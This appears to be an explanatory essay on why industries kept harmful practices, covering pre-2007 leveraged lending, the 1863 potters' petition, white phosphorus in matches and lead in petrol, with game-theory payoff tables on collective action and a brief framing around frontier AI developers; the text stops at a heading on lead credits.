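# What ended past industries' persistence in harmful practices, and what it means for AI developers

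## Why competing firms keep a practice they know is harmful

Several industries have kept up a harmful practice for years after their leading firms had good evidence of the harm. Match makers went on using a form of phosphorus that destroyed their workers' jaws, and refiners went on putting lead in petrol. This persistence has more than one cause. Firms often blame competition, saying that whoever stops first loses business to rivals. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all stopped, but each loses by stopping alone. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, describe their own position this way. Whether the description is true of a given industry matters because a remedy for competitive pressure can be useless or harmful where firms persist for some other reason.

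### Bank lending in 2007

The American banks that financed corporate buyouts before the financial crash left an unusually clear record of the problem. They made leveraged loans, which typically went to companies with weak credit ratings, often to pay for a takeover by a private equity firm (an investor that buys whole companies, largely with borrowed money). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, described in its final report how the terms loosened as the market grew. Some loans let the borrower pay interest by issuing more debt. Others dropped the usual covenants, the clauses that limit a company's other borrowing and require it to keep a minimum amount of cash. Banks kept some of these loans and sold much of the rest to investors.

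In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the *Financial Times* that the bank, one of the biggest lenders to private equity, was not pulling back. He said things would get complicated when the easy money stopped, but while the music lasted "you've got to get up and dance."

Prince explained the remark three years later, in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010). He said he had meant only leveraged loans, not mortgages. Private equity firms had pushed the banks into accepting bad terms, and he believed no major bank could stop making such loans on its own. He said the banks could not agree to stop together either, because lawyers would have warned him that he would go to jail if he called his counterparts to propose it. That left regulators as the remaining way to restrain the banks. Henry Paulson, Treasury secretary at the time,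 recalled in his memoir that Prince asked officials at a dinner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 26 June 2007 whether they could not "order us not to take all these risks". Prince confirmed this when the commission's interviewer read him the passage.

As the former chief executive of a bank that had needed rescue, Prince had an incentive to say he had no choice. Paulson's recollection makes that account more credible because it places the request before the losses. The account is also supported by a confidential letter of February 2008, in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2008), the regulator of national banks, told Citigroup that it had lowered its standards for leveraged finance to match current market practice. But the OCC also found that Citigroup's independent risk managers had played no discernible part in holding risk down, which suggests the bank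 had not tried very hard to resist. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth, in *Citigroup* (2014), mainly blames the bank's strategy of fast, high-risk growth and failures by managers and regulators. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report in Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince Confirms That Risky Behavior Drives Out Prudent* (2010), Prince testified that Citigroup could have lost market share or key employees if it had stopped alone, but no big bank stopped, so the claim was never tested.

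The crash ended the lending. In the summer of 2007 investors stopped buying the loans, and the banks had to hold the loans they had already promised to make. By October Citigroup expected to write off $1.4 billion on buyout loans, which the finance blog Calculated Risk (2007) reported alongside Prince's remark about the music. That was a small part of the bank's losses. Wilmarth counts more than $130 billion of write-downs across all its loans and investments by the end of 2009, along with $45 billion of new federal capital and $500 billion of other federal help.

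The rules that followed the boom were soft. Regulators had already issued guidance in 2001, when the OCC (2001) blamed an earlier round of bad loans partly on relaxed standards, but it had not prevented the boom. In March 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (Federal Reserve, 2013). The agencies now expected banks to define acceptable levels of debt, cap their exposure, and lend only where the borrower could reduce its debt to a sustainable level over a reasonable period. Loose lending still returned. In early 2020 the same three agencies judged the risk in leveraged loans elevated and lenders' protections weaker, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Regulators say leveraged loan risk elevated* (2020).

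On 5 December 2025 the OCC (2025) and the FDIC withdrew their leveraged lending guidance. They said it was too restrictive and had driven the lending to firms outside bank regulation. They also noted that the agencies had never submitted it to Congress, although the Government Accountability Office had found that they should have. Bank examiners now apply general principles of sound lending, and each bank chooses its own definition of a leveraged loan. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its version that month, though the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), considered it unclear whether that version had any legal effect.

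### The potters' petition of 1863

Prince's request had a precedent in the Staffordshire potteries. In 1863 twenty-six of the district's principal firms, out of about 180 works, asked the Home Secretary to bring their trade under the Factory Act, which already limited children's labour in textile mills. That September the British magazine *Once a Week* described the children's work. About two thousand boys had started between the ages of six and ten. They lit the fires at six in the morning, turned the potters' wheels by hand, and ran all day between the workbench and a drying room heated to between 120 and 150 degrees, breathing clay dust. Karl Marx, who quoted the firms' memorial in *Capital* four years later, named Josiah Wedgwood and Sons among the signatories. By his account, the firms said that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent these evils and that only legislation would.

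The magazine gave another reason for the petition. Skilled workmen directed the children, kept them idle on Mondays and worked them through Friday nights, and the employers said they could not control those men without the law's help. The men also threatened to quit if a firm brought in steam power to turn the wheels. Firms may have been competing here for workers rather than customers, much as Prince feared losing key employees. The big firms that asked for a law may also have wanted it because it would probably have burdened small manufacturers more, since these told the magazine's informants that they could not afford machinery. Several works had already improved their ventilation and stoves unprompted, so competition did not rule out every improvement. Parliament extended the factory acts to the potteries in 1864.

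### The choice as a table

Suppose two firms share a market and both use a harmful practice. The figures below represent each firm's yearly profit and exclude the harm to everyone else.

| | Firm B stops | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stops** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 1, B earns 10 |
| **Firm A continues** | A earns 10, B earns 1 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Suppose each of two competing firms earns more by continuing a harmful practice, whatever the other does. If its rival stops, a firm earns 10 by continuing and 8 by stopping. If its rival continues, it earns 5 by continuing and 1 by stopping. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms continue and earn 5 each, although each would earn 8 if both stopped. If one firm then stops alone, it earns 4 less and its rival earns 5 more. The rival may well expand the practice to serve the customers it has gained.

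Continuing earns a firm 2 more than stopping if its rival has stopped (10 against 8) and 4 more if its rival has not (5 against 1). A penalty deducted from the profit of any firm that continues must therefore exceed 2 in the first case and 4 in the second to make stopping more profitable.

| Penalty on continuing | If the rival stops | If the rival continues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stopping pays 8, continuing 9 | stopping pays 1, continuing 4 | both continue |
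| 3 | stopping pays 8, continuing 7 | stopping pays 1, continuing 2 | both stop, or both continue |
| 5 | stopping pays 8, continuing 5 | stopping pays 1, continuing 0 | both stop |

A penalty below 2 is too small to change either firm's behavior. A penalty above 4 makes stopping the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither firm needs to know or trust the other. Between 2 and 4, each firm will do what it expects its rival to do, so both stopping and both continuing are stable outcomes. In this range, an agreement to stop can work even if nobody enforces it, because a firm that believes its rival's promise gains nothing by breaking its own.

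The table describes one round, but real firms meet repeatedly. Suppose each firm stops for as long as the other does, and one breach ends the arrangement for good. A firm that cheats gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round, because it then earns 5 instead of 8. If a firm values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the arrangement holds when 3*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2, which means *d* must be at least 0.4. Patient firms can therefore sometimes keep a bargain without any penalty, but only if they can see what the others are doing and expect to be in business together for a long time. A new entrant that never joined the bargain can undo it.

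### Five ways to change the payoffs

A binding rule is a law, tax or treaty that applies to all competitors and carries a penalty. It changes the payoffs in the table directly, but its effect depends on the penalty a firm expects. A fine of 20 with a one-in-ten chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 2, which is too small to change the firm's choice.

A penalty's coverage matters as much as its size. If a penalty of 5 falls on firm A alone, A stops but B continues and earns 10, so the practice moves to B. The OCC and the FDIC said in 2025 that leveraged lending had shifted in a similar way, because the 2013 guidance covered only institutions that the three agencies supervised (Federal Register, 2013). American mortgage regulators had faced the same difficulty before the crash. Susan Bies, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, described to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission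 a concern that stricter terms for the Fed's banks would favour mortgage lenders that the Fed did not regulate. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from supervision by the Fed and the OCC to another federal supervisor, which an internal briefing paper had described as less intrusive.

Liability, a firm's legal duty to pay for harm it has caused, also reduces the profit from continuing a harmful practice. It suits the problem well in principle because the payment grows with the harm, but the payment comes late, if a court orders it at all, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a firm worth 3 causes harm of 100, its owners can lose at most 3. The threat of damages therefore does little to deter such a firm, which lawyers call judgment-proof.

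A shared standard is a safety requirement that the firms in an industry set for themselves, with or without sanctions. Without sanctions, it does not change the payoffs. It can still help in the range between 2 and 4, where firms need only a reason to trust each other, or where firms deal with each other often enough to punish a breach. Otherwise, firms follow the standard only until one of them finds it expensive. With sanctions, such as expulsion from a body that customers or insurers require firms to belong to, a shared standard works much like a private binding rule. Either kind may violate competition law, which is what Prince meant when he spoke of jail.

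Insider disclosure, the release of a firm's internal knowledge by a current or former employee, works mostly by enabling regulators, courts or customers to act. Suppose the law sets a fine of 10 but regulators have a one in ten chance of proving the offence, so the expected penalty is 1. If disclosed internal memoranda raise that chance to one in two, the expected penalty rises to 5, and the firm moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one. If no regulator, court or customer can act on the documents, the payoffs do not change.

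A substitute, meaning a less harmful product or method that does the same job, raises what a firm earns when it stops. If the substitute adds 5 to the profit of any firm that switches, a firm that stops alone earns 6, compared with 5 if it continues, so no penalty is needed. A substitute that adds 3 is not enough by itself, but together with an expected penalty of 1.5 it exceeds the threshold of 4. Effects that are too weak alone can therefore end a practice together, which makes it hard to say afterward which of them ended it.

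### Competition, collusion or plain profit

Everything so far assumes that the firms would earn more if all of them stopped. Often they would not.

Firms may collude to keep a practice going, for instance by agreeing not to compete on safety or to hold back a cleaner design. The first table then applies with its labels swapped. Each firm earns 8 while both continue. If one switched to the safer product, it would win the other's customers and earn 10, while the other would earn 1. If both switched, each would earn 5. Competition would end the practice if the agreement didn't prevent it. Patient firms can sustain an agreement to continue for the same reason they can sustain an agreement to stop.

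Alternatively, a firm may keep a harmful practice because continuing is more profitable than stopping, whatever other firms do. For example, it might earn 8 by continuing and 5 by stopping, because workers, customers or the public bear the harm. A monopolist would also continue. Such firms have a strong motive to hide the harm, since the practice is profitable only while the people it hurts do not know about it or cannot prove it.

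Three observations help to tell the causes apart.

| | Competition | Collusion | Plain profit with concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that stops alone | loses customers or staff to rivals | wins customers, and its partners retaliate | gives up the profit, with or without rivals |
| A rule binding on all firms | firms accept it or ask for it, at least in private | firms resist it together | firms resist it, and dispute the harm |
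| Internal records | managers worry about what rivals will do | managers refer to an understanding with rivals | managers worry about what outsiders will find out |

The most telling of these is how firms respond to a proposed rule, because they have something to lose. For leveraged loans, this evidence suggests that competition kept banks lending, at least for Prince, who asked for an order. The mortgage industry behaved differently. In the same years, federal agencies drafted guidance asking lenders to check that borrowers could afford their payments after the rate went up. The American Bankers Association objected that the guidance overstated the risk, and the industry helped to delay and weaken it. Lenders who felt trapped by one another would have had reason to welcome it. Even in leveraged lending, the motives were mixed. A bank that sells a loan keeps the fee and passes on much of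 the risk, and Elliot Ganz of the LSTA, the trade body for the corporate loan market, told SFNet that regulators after the crisis had looked hard at loans that banks made in order to sell.

The test can mislead. A large firm may ask for a rule because the rule would ruin smaller firms, and it is fair to suspect the potters of this. A firm may call for regulation in public while its lobbyists work against each actual bill, so a request is stronger evidence when it is specific and the firm has something to lose by it. The cause can also change over time. An industry may at first conceal a harm for profit, then continue after the harm is public because each firm is waiting for the others to move.

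Misjudging why firms keep a harmful practice leads to the wrong remedy. An antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid, would have allowed Prince to make his telephone calls. But the same exemption would have protected firms that were already colluding to keep a safer product off the market.

### What would show that a mechanism worked

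Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out some claims. The 2013 guidance, for example, cannot have ended the lending boom that collapsed in 2007. Firms that see a law coming may change their methods while legislators are still debating it, so the relevant date may be earlier than the law's. It also helps to know the lag, meaning the years between an industry learning of a harm and ending the practice. If firms knew of a harm for forty years and gave up the practice within three years of a tax, the tax is a more likely cause than the knowledge. But timing alone is weak evidence, because several things usually change in the same few years.

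Stronger evidence comes from comparing a country that bans a practice with a neighbour that does not, or firms covered by a rule with firms left out, provided that the two were alike to begin with. In their account of leveraged lending after 2013, the agencies compared banks, which lost market share, with lenders outside the guidance, which gained it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the agencies were justifying a repeal, gave no figures in their statement, and did not say how fast the unregulated lenders would have grown without the guidance.

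The last question, what would have happened without the mechanism, is the hardest to answer and the most important for industry histories. The practice may have been dying already, or a cheaper substitute may have been on its way. Some potteries had better stoves before Parliament acted, so not every child who was spared the drying room was spared because of the Act of 1864. Records of prices, patents and firms' investment plans from before the change are the best guide, because nobody wrote them to explain the outcome.

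A harmful practice can also return after it has ended. The crash of 2007 abruptly stopped loose lending to private equity, but within about twelve years regulators were warning of it again. The crash had removed the buyers for a while, but a bank that turned down a loan could still lose the business to another lender.

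## How poisonous phosphorus left the match industry

Loose lending came back because no rule bound all the lenders. In the match industry, governments eventually imposed rules on every maker, and white phosphorus disappeared from matches about seventy years after the first reports of harm.

White phosphorus catches fire with very little friction, so a match tipped with it would light on any rough surface. Factory workers mixed the phosphorus into a paste, dipped wooden splints in it, dried them and packed them. They breathed the fumes and carried particles from their hands to their mouths. Some developed phosphorus necrosis, which they called phossy jaw. Their gums swelled, their teeth fell out and their jawbones slowly rotted, and surgeons often had to remove the whole jaw. Most doctors thought the poison entered through decayed teeth. Emma Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture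 of Fireworks*, cites the physician Alice Hamilton's estimate that the disease killed 15 to 20 per cent of the people who caught it.

Doctors knew about the disease early. *Phossy Jaw*, a British timeline from the Matchgirls Memorial, dates the first reports, which covered 22 European cases, to 1845. In the mid-1850s, a surgeon in the United States published a pamphlet on nine New York cases, but American match makers kept using white phosphorus for more than fifty years afterward.

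### Regulation short of a ban

European governments first tried to make the work safe. They required employers to install fans, keep the dangerous steps in separate rooms, and provide soap, mouthwash and regular dental inspections. Some capped the share of phosphorus in the paste. Sweden's law of 1870 limited mixers and dippers to six months at a stretch, and stricter rules in 1897 cut the limit to one month. Ward reproduces Swedish figures for the factories that still made phosphorus matches under those rules.

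| Years | Workers in phosphorus-match factories | Cases of necrosis | Cases per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1905 | about 1,100 | 27 | 24.5 |
| 1906–1910 | 1,200 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 1911–1915 | 600 | 6 | 10 |

The rate of disease fell by more than half, but cases continued. A very careful employer could do better. Ward visited a plant that prepared raw phosphorus and had paid for frequent dental care almost since it opened. Its doctor remembered one probable case in twenty years.

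Most employers were less careful, and the official counts were probably too low. Britain recorded 37 cases between 1893 and 1898. Some makers hid cases even though the country had only 25 match factories to inspect. Three firms employed about 2,900 of some 4,150 workers, according to the *Report on the Manufacture of Matches*, a summary of the official British inquiry. The National Archives' *A Case of Phosphorus Necrosis* reproduces a report of one prosecution for failing to notify the factory inspector. In 1898 a court fined the London firm Bryant and May for what the Matchgirls Memorial's timeline calls "systematic neglect". Austrian investigators found that most cases in Austria stayed unknown despite compulsory notification.

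The rules were also expensive. John Andrews, secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, reviewed the European experience in a report for the federal Bureau of Labor (1910). He found that strict rules had helped push small makers out of business, and that many makers had defied the limits on phosphorus content.

### National bans and the Berne Convention

Finland gave up on regulation and banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872. Denmark followed in 1874, after two of its hospitals had treated eleven cases of the disease in the previous five years, from an industry of only 256 workers. According to Andrews, neither country had another case in the next thirty-five years. That is strong evidence for a ban, since rules on ventilation and hygiene had never stopped the disease completely.

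France banned white phosphorus in 1897 for a different reason. Its government ran the match industry as a monopoly and had to compensate sick workers itself. Officials saw that these payments were reducing the profit and asked experts to find a replacement. The experts found phosphorus sesquisulphide, which makes matches that strike anywhere and does not poison the workers. The monopoly had no rivals, so competition cannot explain why it had used white phosphorus until then. It changed once its owner had to pay for the harm and had found an alternative.

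Private makers in exporting countries were in a harder position, because if their country alone banned white phosphorus, they had to sell a more expensive match abroad against foreign firms that still used it. Belgian makers, tired of strict regulation, said in 1895 that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries would adopt one too. Sweden banned the sale of phosphorus matches at home but let its factories make them for export, including to the United States, until 1920.

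Switzerland banned white phosphorus in 1898 and the Netherlands in 1901. In 1906 the International Association for Labor Legislation, a reform body, secured a conference at Berne to deal with the export problem. France, Germany, Italy, Denmark, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty there that banned making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches. The import clause protected makers from cheaper poisonous matches in each signatory's home market, but it could not protect their sales in countries that stayed out. Trade restrictions later supported the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in much the same way. Britain's delegate abstained on government instructions, but Parliament passed a ban in December 1908 and Britain then joined the treaty. China, Japan and India had joined by 1925.

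### The Salvation Army's safe matches

The Salvation Army, a Christian charity, had tried to compete without the poison. In 1891 it opened a factory in east London to make safety matches, which carry no phosphorus on the head and light only against a strip of harmless red phosphorus on the box. The charity's newspapers urged members to pester their grocers to stock the brand.

In 1893 a dozen boxes of the Salvation Army's matches cost 2½d, against 1¼d for ordinary matches. Even the Army's own members reportedly bought the cheaper ones, according to *‘Matches and Morals’*, an article from its own archive. Its factory closed temporarily in December 1894. *The Salvation Army match factory*, a collectors' history, records that by 1899 the factory employed 65 people in a building with room for 300. Bryant and May took it over in 1901.

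The failure shows that few customers would pay double to protect match workers, but it is a poor measure of how much makers saved by using white phosphorus. The Salvation Army also paid higher wages than other makers, which raised its price, and its safety matches were less convenient than matches that struck anywhere. Bryant and May, a much larger firm, announced in 1901 that it would stop using white phosphorus, about nine years before the British ban took effect. It did so after a public conviction and years of tightening rules, which had probably reduced what it saved by using the poison.

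### Why no American state would act first

American makers said phossy jaw had not been serious in their factories for twenty years. Hamilton later recalled that medical men had assured her the country had no phossy jaw because its factories were so clean. In her account, reprinted in Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017), Andrews then showed her his evidence.

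In 1909 government agents visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories and learned of 16 definite cases, mostly by talking to managers. Andrews visited workers' homes around just three of the factories and found 82. The final count passed 150, including four deaths. One modern factory accounted for 40 cases, and 15 of those people had lost one or both jaws. Workers feared losing their jobs if they talked, and some employers had never warned them of the danger. About 65 per cent of the 3,591 employees worked where they were exposed to the fumes.

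Concealment therefore helped keep the practice going, but Andrews mostly blamed competition. One company, which he did not name, had sold thousands of boxes of non-poisonous strike-anywhere matches four or five years earlier. Customers did not know about the danger and did not ask for the new match, so the company dropped it, although its president put the extra manufacturing cost at less than 5 per cent. These matches still lit on wood and cloth after several years in storage, which Andrews used to refute an excuse that they could not work in the American climate.

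The makers' response to a proposed ban supports his diagnosis. The company that held the American patent on sesquisulphide matches offered in writing to let its competitors use it on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large makers, in Ohio and Pennsylvania, said they would gladly comply with a uniform law.

The states faced a similar problem. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994) reports that nearly all interested parties supported abolition, but no state wanted to act first and drive the industry into other states. The federal government had no power to regulate business within a state. New York considered banning the sale of white phosphorus matches, largely because they caused fires. The newspaper item *Safety Match Is Condemned* reported that the plan stalled after experts objected that a woman holding a baby could not light a safety match.

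### The patent and the tax

Reformers and business leaders used a tax to get around the limits on federal power. Andrews's association drafted the bill, as he explained in a letter that De Leon printed in a socialist newspaper (*An Open Letter*, 1913).

Diamond Match, the largest American match maker, held the patent. Appalachian History dates it to 1910, but Andrews, drawing on his work in 1909, had already reported the holder's offer to share it. President Taft publicly asked Diamond to give the patent up, and it did so on 28 January 1911, before any law required its rivals to change.

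The House of Representatives passed the tax by 162 votes to 31 on 28 March 1912, according to Voteview's roll call record, and Taft signed it on 9 April. From July 1913 makers owed two cents for every hundred white phosphorus matches. They also had to register, post bonds and put tax stamps on their packets. The act banned imports from the same date, which closed the American market to Sweden's export factories. It banned exports a year later.

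The tax was very large for such a cheap product. In 1914 American factories made about 20.3 million gross of matches worth $12.6 million. At 144 boxes to the gross, the average box was worth about 0.43 cents at the factory. The 2-cent tax on a box of 100 would have raised its cost to more than five times that average. Boxes varied in size, so this comparison is rough, but even on a box of 50 the tax would have been more than twice the average value.

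It is more useful to compare the tax with what the maker saved by using white phosphorus. If white phosphorus cut costs by at most 5 per cent, it saved no more than about 0.02 cents a box. The tax on a hundred matches was roughly ninety times that. According to the payoff table, a tax a tenth as large would still have made stopping more profitable whatever a rival did, provided that the government could collect it.

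### Whether the tax, the substitute or the patent release was decisive

The substitute was not enough by itself. An American company had made and sold it, then given it up over a difference of a few per cent. Binding rules had worked in Finland and Denmark even before anyone had a harmless strike-anywhere match, when the main alternative was the safety match. A tax also worked in Russia, which began taxing white phosphorus matches in 1892 and doubled the rate in 1905. By 1906, only one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus.

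In *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated*, Myers and McGlothlin (1996) credit the American tax first and say the substitute helped. That seems right, because the tax removed the reason to use white phosphorus and the substitute made the change cheap enough for makers to support it.

The effect of the patent release is harder to isolate, because the tax became law within fifteen months and makers could see it coming. The release probably mattered most politically, because a prohibitive tax on white phosphorus would have made every competitor dependent on Diamond while it controlled the best substitute. Congress recognized this risk, and in early 1911 the House wanted to know whether the substitutes were free from patent control. Daily People's *The Deadly Grip of Private Ownership* (1911) mocked the inquiry as deference to private property.

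Diamond gained something from the law, since it could sell the safer match without being undercut and the import ban removed some foreign competition. But the ban's protection was modest. Imports were worth only about $220,000 in 1908, against domestic output of $5.6 million in 1905. Diamond also gave up a patent that could have earned it royalties or a near-monopoly once the tax took effect, which a firm using the law to drive out its rivals would not have done. Diamond was still the dominant maker between the wars, but the law did not create the industry's concentration. The number of factories had already fallen from 75 in 1870 to 16 in 1909.

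### The fireworks plants

The tax applied only to matches. Since about 1904, American firms had also been putting white phosphorus into small fireworks that children set off by stamping on them. In 1925 Ward and her colleagues at the Bureau of Labor Statistics found three plants still doing this, with 71 workers in their phosphorus departments. Fourteen people had developed necrosis from the plants, 13 of them women, and two had died of it.

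Liability had put only uneven pressure on the firms. One woman settled for $16,500, another signed away her claim for $50, and a state commission rejected a third woman's claim because the state's compensation law did not cover occupational diseases.

Unlike the match makers, the fireworks firms were still looking for a good substitute, so their continued use of white phosphorus does not prove that the tax alone explains why the match makers stopped. But they described the same competitive pressure. In April 1925 one manufacturer wrote to the bureau that it wanted to stop using white phosphorus but felt compelled to continue until its competitors stopped too, and it asked for a federal prohibition. The following January the fireworks makers' trade association resolved to support the Department of Labor's efforts to get white phosphorus out of the industry.

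## How lead was taken out of petrol

The makers of leaded petrol went to Washington in May 1925 to argue against banning it, a month after a fireworks maker had asked for a federal ban on white phosphorus. They won, and lead stayed in American petrol for another seventy years.

Refiners added lead to petrol to prevent engine knock. A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. If part of the mixture burns too early, the engine knocks and loses power. Higher compression makes an engine more powerful but makes knocking worse, so powerful cars need high-octane petrol, which resists burning early.

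In 1921 General Motors was far behind Ford in sales, and the engine of its Cadillac knocked. Needleman (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the company's research chief, Charles Kettering, ordered an urgent search for a remedy. His laboratory settled on tetraethyl lead, and petrol containing it went on sale in February 1923.

Ethanol also prevents knocking. According to historian William Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history*, industry executives falsely claimed that lead had no alternative. But lead was a cheaper way to raise octane, as *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) points out. A few grams treated a gallon, while ethanol had to replace a sizeable part of the fuel. Lead was also easier to control commercially. General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and the company owned patents on using it in petrol,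 whereas anyone could distil ethanol.

### The deaths of 1924 and the Surgeon General's conference

In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service about lead from exhausts. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley, who had headed the work on the fuel at General Motors, admitted that the company had no experimental data. He still predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

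General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the question. Rosner and Markowitz trace the contract's revisions in *A 'Gift of God'?*. At first, the contract barred the bureau from issuing progress reports to newspapers. By August 1924, it gave Ethyl the right to approve any paper before publication. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their own letters in case one leaked.

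In late October 1924, five workers died within days at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the 49 workers there suffered tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms of severe poisoning. Reporters soon learned of more deaths at DuPont and General Motors plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings, which cleared the fuel.

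Scientists at Harvard and Yale attacked the bureau's study, and the Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the physician who had written about phossy jaw, said nobody could control lead across a whole country, even if a factory might control its own.

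Ethyl suspended sales that month. Rosner and Markowitz place the suspension at the end of the conference and treat it as a victory for the critics. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, dates it to 5 May, before the conference met, and regards it as public relations.

The Surgeon General appointed seven experts, who had about seven months to report. They examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded fuel and others who did not. In January 1926 they found "no good grounds" for a ban if proper regulations governed the fuel's distribution and use. They also warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that their short study could not detect, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed, but Congress never funded the research, and Ethyl paid for the follow-up studies.

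### Robert Kehoe and Clair Patterson

Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist whom General Motors had hired in 1924, ran those studies. At the conference he promised that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard to the public. He argued that until then, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, under which a company could not put such a substance into general use until someone had proved it harmless.

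Kehoe's position had some force in 1925, when critics had little data on exhaust fumes and the benefits of better engines were obvious. But it meant that millions of people would breathe lead while scientists looked for proof, and that the companies selling the fuel would pay for most of the research. Cigarette makers later relied on a similar demand for proof. Industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. According to Needleman, industry supplied almost all the money for American lead research for the next fifty years, and most of it went to Kehoe.

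Kehoe's central scientific claim was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He had found it in factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead and in villagers outside Mexico City. But both comparison groups had also been exposed to lead, the workers because their plant was contaminated and the villagers because they ate from dishes that contained it.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the error while using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth. His samples contained far more lead than they should have, and he traced the excess to his chemicals and the laboratory air. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, then measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies. Modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry, so the level Kehoe called "normal" was common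 but not natural.

When a medical journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper in 1965, he recommended publishing it so that readers could see how little Patterson understood. Patterson later said that a group from Ethyl had offered him research money in return for favourable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1966 both men testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee. Kehoe said lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen, but his earlier samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites. Patterson cited measurements from a national network that showed it rising.

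### Why the firms did not stop

Competition partly explains why the industry kept using lead. General Motors wanted better engines because it was losing to Ford, and a refiner that gave up lead alone would have had to pay more for octane than its rivals did. But the extra cost was modest. In the mid-1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the real difference in cost between leaded and unleaded petrol at less than two cents a gallon.

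The firms' response to regulation points more strongly to profit. When the EPA issued a rule in 1973 that would cut lead across the industry, Ethyl, DuPont, two other manufacturers and the refiners' trade association sued to overturn it. Several match makers had welcomed a ban on white phosphorus, but a rule that bound everyone was worse than no rule for the additive makers, because lead was the product they sold. Their control over research made harm hard to prove, which let them keep selling it.

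### Catalytic converters and the first American rules

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year. The car makers, which the Justice Department had accused in 1969 of colluding to delay exhaust controls, turned to the catalytic converter. This device uses a catalyst to change the pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases, but lead ruins the catalyst.

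In January 1973 the EPA therefore ordered larger petrol stations to sell at least one unleaded grade from July 1974. Cars with converters had to have a filler inlet that leaded nozzles did not fit. Oil companies challenged the order, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of it in *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974). The court observed that refining petrol without lead was "neither difficult nor very expensive". The main expense was cleaning or replacing pipes and tanks that had carried leaded fuel for years.

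That order protected converters but left older cars burning leaded petrol. The EPA dealt with those cars under a separate power to regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Bridbord and Hanson, two employees in their first years at the agency, did most of the drafting. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), they recall that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job and that the federal health department opposed them. They thought Patterson was probably right, but his findings did not point to a particular limit on lead in petrol, and a successful attack on him in court could have defeated the rule. They relied instead on a broader range of research, including evidence that children swallowed lead in dust and dirt near busy roads.

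An environmental group obtained a court order that forced the EPA to decide, and the agency issued the rule in late 1973. A panel of three judges set it aside, but in March 1976 the full D.C. Circuit reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The manufacturers had argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm. The majority answered that to endanger people means to threaten them with harm, so the EPA could act on a significant risk before anyone proved an injury. The ruling ended the legal advantage of demanding proof of harm first, as Kehoe had done in 1925.

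The EPA postponed the first limits on refineries until 1979. It then tightened them in steps.

| From | Limit on lead for most refineries |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams a gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol (0.8 in the first year for refineries that raised unleaded output) |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
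| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1996 | no lead additives in petrol for motor vehicles |

The phase-out nearly stalled in 1981, when the Reagan White House announced a review that was widely expected to weaken it. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, the EPA instead tightened the rules in October 1982, and many refiners who had fought regulation came to oppose the White House's plans. New evidence of harm had made the rules harder to weaken, but the refiners also had a commercial motive. Newell and Rogers explain that several large firms had already bought equipment to raise octane without lead. These firms wanted to keep the rules and remove the exemptions for their smaller competitors.

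### How lead credits worked

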